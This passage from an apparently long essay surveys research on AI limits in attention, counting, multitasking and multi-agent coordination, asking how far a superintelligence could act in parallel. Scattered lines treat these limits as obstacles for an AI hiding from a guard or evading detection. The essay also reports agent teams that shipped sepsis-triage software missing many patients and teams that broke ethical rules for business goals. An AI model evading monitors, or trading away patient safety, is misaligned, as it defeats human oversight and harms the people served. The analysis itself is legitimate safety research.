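The same model is also the main exception to the finding about attention. Its top heads favored the wrong place in 68 percent of misses at N = 2 and 51 percent at N = 3, and disabling the top ten hurt it much less than it hurt small models. Larger networks seem to spread the work over more heads, so we may learn little about a frontier model by watching only a few. The evidence from removing distractors is stronger, because that intervention helped larger models more. Repeating these measurements requires access to a network's internals, so outside researchers can't simply run them on GPT-6 Astra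 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Is the limit built in?

Gong also trained very small networks only on the N-back. With one layer of attention, d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. With two layers, it stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N, which means the networks made almost no errors.

A single layer has difficulty because it outputs an average of letters, and an average with fixed weights can't show whether two particular letters are the same. The network has to detect a match indirectly, through changes in its attention weights. In a two-layer network, the first layer can copy the letter from N places earlier into the current position, and the second can then compare the two letters directly, without interference from the rest of the sequence. This works only if the network has a suitable way of encoding positions, and networks without one failed at every N.

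The 15 language models had at least six layers, so lack of depth doesn't explain their errors. Their design allows a nearly perfect solution, but training on general text didn't produce it. The limit therefore looks more like a result of using the same codes for many purposes than a law about neural networks. But the tiny networks could do only one thing, so they don't prove that a general-purpose model could be equally free of interference.

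Making a model larger doesn't seem to be enough to remove interference between items. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested how well models with between 0.6 billion and more than 600 billion trained weights recalled information despite interference from earlier information. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of interfering items, with no sign of leveling off, and input length did not explain the fall. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), differences in model size accounted for about half of the variation in how well models recalled an original item despite later ones, but only 6 percent of the variation in how well they recalled the latest item despite earlier ones. Tracking where people are now depends mainly on the second ability.

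A model can do worse on a memory task when it gets images instead of text. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an N-back task, in which they had to judge whether an X was in the same position as it had been N grids earlier. Given a single 7-by-7 grid, Qwen2.5-VL-7B located the X correctly 80.5 percent of the time in an image and 53.5 percent of the time in text. Yet it did worse at the N-back with images, and at N = 2 and N = 3 it could hardly tell matches from non-matches. Its answers followed a comparison with the previous grid, even when the instructions specified an earlier one. The largest models tested had 32 billion trained weights, and none was a frontier model.

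Better models overcome some of these limits. *CheeseBench* (2026) gave models versions of tests designed for rats, including the radial arm maze, in which an animal collects food from several arms and must remember which ones it has emptied. The best open-weight model solved the maze 10 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved it 90 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 every time. The paper concludes that the models' basic design doesn't cause the failure. This is good evidence that models can keep track of a few arms in a maze, but following hundreds of moving people is much harder.

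### What newer models do

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave newer models search tasks much like those in Campbell and colleagues' study. When the screen showed 32 letters and no single feature distinguished the target, GPT-4o did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98 percent of the time.

The two models reached their answers differently. When a single feature revealed the target, GPT-5.5 wrote about the same amount of reasoning however many letters there were. When no single feature did, it wrote about five more tokens for each extra letter, much as people take longer to search a fuller display. In a search for a T among Ls of the same color, with no T present, its reasoning grew from about 80 tokens for 4 letters to 422 for 32. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote only three or four tokens in that task and was always right. So a newer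 model can sometimes take in 32 items without writing out a check of each one.

But when Opus was asked whether a picture of vertical bars contained a tilted one, it was right only 51 times out of 100. People find this easy because a tilted bar stands out. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the same pictures, though it wrote about three and a half times as much reasoning as when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones.

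In counting, models differ enormously. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, asked nine models to count dots and recorded the largest number up to which each stayed at least 80 percent accurate. These are six of the nine:

| Model | Exact counting of dots, up to | Exact counts on photographs of 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51% |
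| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 22% |

Some of these ranges are very uncertain, and Claude Sonnet 5's could be anywhere from 6 to 50. The models also used a little hidden reasoning, so this was not quite a test of a single glance. Still, 150 dots is far more than the four or so that people can take in without counting. Photographs were much harder, even for the two best models.

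Jia and colleagues then let the models point to objects by placing numbered tags on them as they counted. This mostly failed to improve accuracy, and it made some models worse. Pointing had helped in the work of Haputhanthri and colleagues, but they had trained their models to do it, while Jia and colleagues gave a new tool to models that often missed what they were pointing at. Pointing probably helps only a system that can point precisely.

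*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) gives the clearest recent case of a model having the right information and misusing it. The researchers showed GPT-6.1 a picture of 173 shapes and asked it to list each shape with its position and to give totals. The list was perfect, but the totals in the same answer added up to 188. Across 50 pictures, GPT-6.1 wrote 20 perfect lists and gave wrong totals with 19 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists and gave wrong totals with all of them.

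An ordinary program that counts the entries in the list removes this kind of mistake. When the prompt asked for the list first, the program cut GPT-6.1's counting errors by 85 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 99 percent. Asking the same model three times and combining the answers helped much less. The program made little difference on aerial and document images because the lists were missing objects. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) describes a related failure in smaller open models. Simple classifiers could recover the correct number of objects from the models' internal activity, but the models then gave the wrong number.

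The newest frontier models are still uneven at visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra did poorly on counting, but it solved 83 percent of Su and colleagues' everyday visual questions about fine differences between similar things. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes puzzles such as counting tangled loops, and people solved 96 percent of its tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 11 percent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

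In *FlowBench* (2026), by contrast, GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category of question about distances and positions in real scenes. On questions such as how many objects are near a given one, it was right 86 percent of the time and people were right 71 percent of the time, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. But on the simulated scenes, people did better than all the standard models.

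### The price of looking twice

Models can also look more closely at part of a picture. Shi and colleagues tested this on crowded computer screens, where the model had to click on a particular item. Gemini 3.8 missed 65 percent less often when it could zoom in on the area of its first guess and choose again, even though the full-size image already contained the necessary detail.

Zooming, pointing and listing can improve accuracy, but they turn a parallel task into a serial one. In the search for a missing T, GPT-5.5 used about 12.5 extra tokens per letter. If the same rate held for 1,000 people in a train station, checking them all would take 12,500 tokens, or about two minutes at 100 tokens a second, and most of them would have moved by then. Dividing the picture among many instances would be faster, but no single instance would be attending to the whole station.

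## Can one network do many tasks at once?

People may find it hard to do several tasks at once because the tasks share internal codes. Psychologists and computer scientists have turned this idea into a mathematical theory that predicts which tasks a network, whether a brain or a machine, can do together.

### When two tasks clash

*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) defines a task as a link from one kind of input to one kind of output. Two tasks clash directly if they share an input or an output. They clash indirectly if the network has learned a third task that links the input of one to the output of the other.

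Suppose someone sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has learned three tasks:

- *Color to voice*: name the color of the ink aloud.
- *Word to voice*: read the word aloud.
- *Word to hand*: press the key that matches the word.

Reading aloud clashes with naming the ink because both need the voice, and with pressing the key because both use the word. Naming the ink and pressing the key share nothing, but they can still interfere with each other. Pressing the right key requires processing the word, and naming the ink requires having the voice ready. The habit of reading connects the two, so the person may say "red" when the ink is green. So only one of the three tasks can be done safely at a time. Someone who had never learned to read aloud could name the ink and press the key together.

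To find a network's capacity, we can draw a dot for each task and a line between every two tasks that clash. The capacity is the size of the largest set of dots with no lines between them. Here the three dots form a triangle, so the capacity is one. If we remove reading aloud from the network, the other two tasks no longer clash, so the capacity is two.

Learning a new skill can reduce how much a network can do at once. For example, a network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs that has learned only 10 tasks, each with its own input and output, can do all 10 together. If it has learned all 100 possible tasks, then for any two that don't share an input or output, a third links the input of one to the output of the other, so the network can do only one task at a time.

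Petri and colleagues tested the theory on 480 small networks, each trained on 4 to 30 tasks, one task at a time. They recorded the average activity each task produced inside a network and counted two tasks as sharing a code if their patterns were very similar. They used these matches to draw each network's graph and predict its capacity. The predictions agreed almost perfectly with the largest number of tasks each network could do at once with 90 percent accuracy. This strongly supports the theory for simple four-layer networks, but a frontier model is far larger and has a different design.

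### Why size helps less than it seems to

The largest set of tasks that a network can do at once grows in proportion to the network's size. But Petri and colleagues also considered an unpredictable environment, where the network doesn't control which tasks come up together. In that environment, the expected number of tasks it can do at once grows much more slowly.

A simplified calculation shows how these two results fit together. Suppose a network has learned *M* tasks and each clashes with five others at random. A theorem that mathematicians attribute to Pál Turán guarantees a clash-free set of at least *M*/6 tasks. But if the environment picks *m* tasks at random, they form *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair clashes with probability *p* = 5/(*M* − 1). The chance that none of them clash is about

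(1 − *p*)^(*m*(*m* − 1)/2).

| Tasks learned | Best set free of clashes | Largest random set that is probably free of clashes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 17 | 5 |
| 10,000 | at least 1,667 | 53 |
| 1,000,000 | at least 166,667 | 527 |

When the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, the number the network can do at once (the last column) grows only about tenfold. Even so, 53 unrelated tasks at once would be far more than any person can do. The limit becomes severe when tasks share more. If every task clashes with a tenth of the others, the network can do only four at once, however large it is.

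The calculation also suggests that an AI system would benefit from choosing its own tasks. If it planned an operation, it could combine tasks that don't clash, but it would lose this advantage if other people's actions determined its tasks.

A large capacity can also hide a serious weakness, because the tasks that matter most may all clash with each other. Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, therefore asked what happens with the worst set of tasks. They considered a network with *n* inputs and *n* outputs, each linked to *d* on the other side. They proved that the network always has some set of *n* tasks, using every input and output once, of which at most

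9*n*/√*d*

can run together without interference. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is at most 450 tasks if *d* is 400, and at most 300 if *d* is 900. The proof works by counting. A well-connected network has so many sets of *n* tasks that there aren't enough large clash-free groups for every set to contain one.

The theorem gives only an upper limit. The true number can be far lower, and it is one if every input is linked to every output. The formula also restricts nothing until *d* exceeds 81. For deeper networks with many connections, Alon and colleagues proved a tighter limit.

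They also found that designers can guarantee that at least half of any small enough set of tasks can run together, if the network has few short loops of connections. No higher guarantee is possible once a third task connects two others, because only one of those two can run at a time.

### Learning quickly or working in parallel

A network could avoid these clashes by using separate codes for every task, but that would make learning slower. If color naming and color sorting use the same code for color, practice at one also improves the other. With separate codes, the network has to learn to recognize colors twice.

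The number of codes also grows quickly. With 1,000 kinds of input and 1,000 kinds of output, a network that shares as much as possible needs 1,000 sets of codes, one for each input, while a network that shares nothing needs a million, one for each possible task.

Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, studied this trade-off in a deep network that controlled a simulated drone over an ocean. The drone received a GPS position and a camera image. From either input, it could report an object's location in the image or its type, such as whale or boat. This gives four tasks, but at most two can run at once because simultaneous tasks need separate inputs and outputs.

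In one experiment, the researchers varied how many of the network's internal units the tasks shared, from none to all. More sharing made learning faster but caused more errors when the network did two tasks together. Interference still caused some errors even when the tasks shared none of these units.

In another experiment, the network started with highly shared codes and spent between 0 and 90 percent of its training doing two tasks together. More of this training slowed learning but made the codes more separate, especially in the later layers. In some of these networks, doing two tasks together no longer caused extra errors.

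The drone's tasks link every input to every output, so the theory predicts that a network with shared codes can do only one at a time. Training removed that limit by changing the codes. The number of tasks a network can do at once therefore depends on both the tasks and how the network learned them. This might also explain why people can talk while walking but can't do two sums at once.

Petri and colleagues therefore side with the researchers who see the delay between two quick tasks as people's way of avoiding mix-ups, not a built-in bottleneck.

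### How many rules can a language model follow?

Researchers can easily test language models by asking them to do more and more in one request. This is a rougher test of multitasking, because most of these studies add rules about a single piece of writing rather than separate tasks, but the model still has to follow all the rules as it writes.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting et al., 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write business reports that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68 percent of them. The two strongest models, which reasoned before answering, were nearly perfect up to at least 150 words and then declined. Others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest soon fell to between 7 and 15 percent.

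Reasoning models also took longer when they had more to do. OpenAI's o3 took 26 seconds with 10 required words and 220 seconds with 250. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, took roughly 10 seconds regardless of the number of words, but its accuracy fell quickly as the number grew. o3 seems to have done better partly by turning a parallel job into a serial one, much as GPT-5.5 did when it searched crowded pictures.

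These results are now out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 post by Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, repeated the test on three of the original models with similar results, then tested newer ones. Voss, who wrote the post, reports that older models struggled beyond 200 to 300 words, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could handle far more.

But including a required word is about the simplest rule there is, and a model has to obey it only once. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) used stricter rules that applied every time a certain word appeared. The model had to copy a meaningless text while replacing particular words with others, so a computer could check every replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 such rules with 95 percent accuracy, but only about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing.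 Accuracy therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave newer models different kinds of rules for a short essay, such as a required closing sentence, an exact number of paragraphs and a list of forbidden words. An essay passed only if it obeyed every rule.

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all | Gemini 3.5 Flash obeyed all | Implied accuracy per rule for Claude Sonnet 5 |
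|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | about 95% or less |

The fall to zero may not be a total collapse, because a model can obey most of the rules and still rarely obey all of them. If it obeys each of *N* rules with probability *q*, independently of the others, it obeys all of them with probability *q*^*N*. At 95 percent accuracy per rule, a model would obey all of 80 rules less than 2 percent of the time (0.95⁸⁰). The last column of the table uses this formula in reverse.

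Accuracy per rule seems to fall as rules are added, even though the average rule gets easier because the five hardest rules make up half of a list of 10 but only a sixteenth of a list of 80. This small decline would matter little in most essays, but it would matter a great deal to a system trying to stay hidden if breaking any one of 80 rules would reveal it.

Models can make more errors in ordinary work, even with fewer rules to follow. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models on programming jobs with an average of about 19 rules each. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 86 percent of the rules and GPT-5.5 followed 83 percent. Both models have successors that may do better.

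All 12 models did worse on rules that went against their habits. Opus obeyed 79 percent of these rules and GPT-5.5 obeyed 77 percent. People make a similar mistake when they try to name the green ink a word is printed in but read the word "red" aloud instead, because reading is a well-learned response. The study didn't look inside the models, so their mistakes may have a different cause.

### Does one task spoil another?

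A more direct test is to give a model a problem and a rule together and see whether each makes the other harder. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined formatting rules with trivia, multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. In the most striking result, the arithmetic accuracy of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, fell from 93 to 27 percent.

That comparison is misleading because the 93 percent is for one problem without a formatting rule, while the 27 percent is for three problems in a row with a rule. For a single problem, adding a rule lowered accuracy from 93 to 86 percent. Mittal didn't test three problems without a rule, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 93 to 27 percent the rule caused.

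Another reason to doubt the 27 percent is that o4-mini scored 54 percent with five problems and a rule, although five problems should be harder than three. Mittal's program graded arithmetic by taking the last number in the response, so a rule that changed how a response ended could have affected the score even if the arithmetic was right.

There is better evidence that adding problems makes models break rules. o4-mini obeyed its formatting rule 86 percent of the time when a writing request came with no extra problem. This fell to 84 percent with one arithmetic problem, 71 percent with three and 67 percent with five. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end the response and hardly fell for bans on certain words or on commas. The rule was in the context window the whole time, so the model failed to act on information it had.

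Highlighting the rule and repeating it at the end of the prompt raised compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. But that prompt also left out the original writing request, so the models may have done better partly because they had less to do.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner test in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took only problems that a model had already solved and added five rules that its correct answer already followed. For example, if the answer had three paragraphs, one rule might require three paragraphs. The model could have passed by giving the same answer again.

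Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 21 models, but it solved only 91 percent of these problems the second time. It solved 97 percent of the mathematics problems again and 85 percent of the questions that required combining several facts. GLM-Z1-32B, a smaller open model, could repeat only 38 percent of its successes in programming.

Some of these failures would have happened without the rules, because a model that solves a problem once may have been lucky. Qi and colleagues checked this for six smaller models by rewording mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with rules. Of the problems it had originally solved, Qwen3-32B solved 95.5 percent when they were reworded and 91.3 percent when they came with rules. So the rules caused about half of its failures, and the rest came from rewording the problem or asking again.

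Giving a model several full problems at once can hurt its performance more. *REST* (2025) found that reasoning models could handle several easy problems in one prompt but struggled with hard ones. One small model, R1-7B, solved 54 percent of problems from a mathematics competition when given them separately and 17 percent when given several together. It could write out one solution before starting the next, so having the other problems in the same prompt was apparently enough to make it do worse.

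### Separate modules and fast switching

The theory's limits apply to networks in which learned tasks share codes and an active input can trigger any task that uses it. A superintelligence's designers could instead put tasks that often occur together in separate modules and let the other tasks share codes. This would take far fewer resources than a million separate sets, though the separate modules would learn less from each other.

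A superintelligence might also be able to block a habit temporarily. If the person in the colored-word example could switch off the link from words to speech, naming the ink would no longer clash with pressing the key. The networks that Petri and colleagues trained already had a set of units that favored the current task. These units evidently didn't suppress the other tasks enough, but a better design might.

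The simplest solution is to take turns so quickly that it makes no difference. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, worked out when this is the better choice. Suppose *m* tasks always arrive together. If the system takes turns, the first task earns its full reward of 1, the second loses *C* because it has to wait, the third loses 2*C*, and so on. Let *r* be the number of successes that separate codes would produce over the system's whole working life, divided by the number that shared codes would produce. Separate codes take longer to learn, so *r* is less than 1. With a fixed number of tasks, their result simplifies to the rule that shared codes and taking turns are better as long as

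*C* < 2(1 − *r*)/(*m* − 1).

If *r* is 0.8 and there are two tasks, taking turns is better unless waiting reduces a task's reward by more than 40 percent. With ten tasks, the threshold is 4.4 percent.

In this formula, an AI system's fast hardware makes *C* small, which favors taking turns. But a company can train a model once and use it for a very long time, so slow learning matters less, *r* gets closer to 1, and separate codes become more attractive. The better choice depends on how urgent the tasks are.

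Current models aren't fast enough to handle everything by switching between tasks. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and needs 50 for each decision, it can make two decisions a second. At that rate, it could supervise 120 machines that each need one decision a minute, but control only two that each need one every second.

Switching also works only if nothing left over from the previous task interferes with the next. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Task Interference* by giving four small and medium-sized models a few completed examples of one task and then a question from another. After three text-only examples, GPT-4.1 mini scored 30 percent lower on tasks with images than after three examples of the same image task. When it switched from images to text, its score fell by only 3 percent.

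The harm is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because examples of the same task help a model, and part of the fall comes from losing that help. But the fall grew to 35 percent after five examples of the earlier task, so that task had more influence as more of it accumulated in the conversation. A system could avoid this by clearing its context window before each switch, but it would then have to reload the information it still needed each time it returned to a task. It could instead give each task its own instance, which would require extra hardware.

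## What do many copies add, and what does coordinating them cost?

Giving each task its own instance keeps the tasks from interfering with each other. Many instances can share one stored copy of the weights, so this takes less memory than it might seem.

To produce a token, a chip fetches the weights from memory and combines them with the numbers that represent the text so far. Fetching is the slow part. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token, at one byte each, and runs on eight chips that together read 27 trillion bytes and do 16 quadrillion calculations per second. Fetching the weights takes

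10¹¹ bytes / (2.7 × 10¹³ bytes/s) ≈ 3.7 milliseconds.

Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the calculations for one token take

2 × 10¹¹ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 0.0125 milliseconds.

If the chips ran only one instance, they would spend over 99 percent of their time waiting for data. The software therefore fetches the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for a batch of instances. In this example, about 300 instances could each run nearly as fast as one running alone. Real batches are often smaller because the chips must also store and read each instance's context.

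### How many copies fit in a data center?

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, roughly estimates how much human labor OpenAI's GPT-5 could match. It puts the model's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, on hardware equivalent to 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and converts those tokens into labor in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million people. The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

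The number of instances is easier to estimate than the number of workers. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough for 2.2 million instances each writing 100 tokens a second.

That figure is for all the hardware on which OpenAI ran its models, at several sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the company's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 1.9 a year later. If it grew steadily, it was near 1.4 gigawatts when Denain and colleagues wrote, and they assumed that 44 percent of it ran models for users. On those numbers, a one-gigawatt data center could run roughly 3.5 million instances of GPT-5. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and a larger model would need more computing per token. But the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to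 Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### How large can one mind be?

Bostrom argues that slow nerve signals limit the size of a brain, because distant parts can't work as a unit if they wait too long for each other. Suppose a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. The one-way trip can then take 5 milliseconds, so the largest possible diameter is

signal speed × 0.005 s.

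Nerve signals travel at up to 120 meters per second, which allows a diameter of 0.6 meters. A sphere of that size has a volume of (π/6) × 0.6³ ≈ 0.11 cubic meters, enough room for about 80 human brains.

For an electronic system, Bostrom gives a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters, about the size of a dwarf planet. (The exponents are missing from the excerpt that AI Impacts reprints.) A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometers across, which implies that signals travel at 210,000 kilometers per second. This is 70 percent of the speed of light in a vacuum and close to its speed in optical fiber. If signals traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the sphere could be up to 1,500 kilometers across, with almost three times the volume.

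Today's neural networks face a tighter limit, because their parts exchange results much more often than every 10 milliseconds. A model that writes 100 tokens a second has 10 milliseconds for each token. If it has 80 layers, each at a different site, a signal has at most 0.125 milliseconds to get from one layer to the next. A signal in fiber can travel 25 kilometers in that time, but covering the full distance would leave no time for calculation. Engineers usually also split single layers across several chips, which requires more exchanges, so the chips that run one instance normally sit close together.

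Separate instances that send each other text can be much farther apart. A message takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world through fiber, and an instance writes only ten tokens in that time. Distance therefore matters much less for a group of copies than how much of the job they can do separately.

### When more copies slow the work down

Amdahl's law, introduced in the first section, gives the best case. If 95 percent of a job can be divided, 1,000 copies finish it

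1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 19.6

times as fast as one, and no number of copies can give a speed-up of more than 20.

The law ignores the time that copies spend keeping each other informed. The computer scientist Neil Gunther added a cost for every pair of workers that must stay consistent:

speed-up = n / (1 + s(n − 1) + cn(n − 1)),

where *n* is the number of workers, *s* is the serial fraction of the job and *c* sets the cost per pair. If *c* is zero, this is Amdahl's law. The table uses *s* = 0.05 and, purely as an illustration, *c* = 0.0001.

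| Copies | Speed-up without communication costs | Speed-up with them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

The best team here has about 97 copies, and 10,000 would be slower than one working alone.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a similar problem. Its agents, which are instances that work in steps and use tools, chose their own tasks from a shared file. Each agent locked the file while using it so that no two would take the same task. Twenty agents completed only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use instead of speed. As more agents worked on a web application, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose again.

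A better structure can reduce the coordination required. A group of nine agents has 36 connections if every agent talks to every other, but only eight if eight of them report to the ninth as manager. The manager may then become the bottleneck. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) therefore treats a team's efficiency as dependent on its structure rather than as a fixed number.

### Which jobs divide well?

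*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked to each other, or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team structure and type of task.

| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent | Best team, relative to one agent |
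|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while others studied its operations and the news. The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team split this work among three agents, one of which checked an inventory that all of them could already see.

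On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. Teams tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Communication also increased token use. Teams with a coordinator used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent, and teams whose members also talked to each other used about six times as many.

The comparison may understate how much copies would help a superintelligence with plenty of hardware. Kim and colleagues gave each team about the same total computing budget as the single agent, so every message left less for reasoning. This tests whether dividing a fixed budget helps, but a system with idle chips would increase its budget as it added copies. The teams were also small, and the models date from 2025.

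Larger groups have done well on searches that split easily into parts. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter as many tokens. Roughly half of the 266 were in places the independent agents had not been told to search. Where both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so each method found flaws the other missed.

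The most impressive example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Each agent averaged about 13 million tokens but only three messages an hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents evidently did most of their work separately. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

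OpenAI has not published a comparison with a smaller group, so we don't know how much the last 9,000 agents contributed. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. A proof also suits this approach unusually well, because only one agent has to succeed and a computer can check the result. If the agents were hiding from a guard, however, one agent's failure could expose them all.

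### Do copies cooperate perfectly?

Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the conflicts of human organizations. Sotala suggests that copies without self-interest could cooperate perfectly without enforcement. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, describes an advanced AI system as a hive of geniuses "moving with perfect coordination and sharing information instantly".

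Current copies fall well short of this even when nobody gives them conflicting goals. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so catching 27 of them would cost at least

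(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. So a stronger model doesn't reliably make a safer team, and a team's performance on one job is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

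Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Teams tested the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a fix. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results of the news job less well.

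The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents pursued business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. The teams were not simply incompetent, since software that treats fewer patients also saves money, which serves a business goal. An agent working on a narrow part of a job can easily overlook a constraint on the whole job.

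Coordination gets harder when the agents serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a limited resource, so they couldn't all get what they wanted. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could send each other messages:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
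|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release queue | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

The clinic result applies to cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In a fourth setting, groups arranged shared meals or trips, and the single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

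The reasons varied. In the computing test, the share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent as teams grew from 4 members to 16. In the meal and trip tasks, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context window in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents did worse when they could message each other than when they could only leave notes in patients' records.

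Simple remedies worked, but each suited only its own setting. When agents had to read all waiting messages before ordering, they succeeded in 73 percent of the cases that Opus 5 had previously failed, compared with 46 percent when the researchers simply reran those cases. Clearer instructions at the clinic raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 percent. That beat the single agent's 84 percent, though it had not received the same instructions. Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents different users to satisfy, so their results don't show how copies with one goal would behave, but an agent that acts before reading its messages would cause trouble in a copy clan too.

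Being identical also creates problems. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two resources, A and B. To complete all eight jobs, at least six had to choose A and at least two had to choose B. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, none of the 24 groups completed every job, and in 17 of them every agent chose A. When each agent saw a different number, nine groups completed every job, although the overall share of agents choosing A barely changed. A human team might have varied enough without being given different numbers. Anthropic saw the same uniformity when 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their part of a project exactly the same name.

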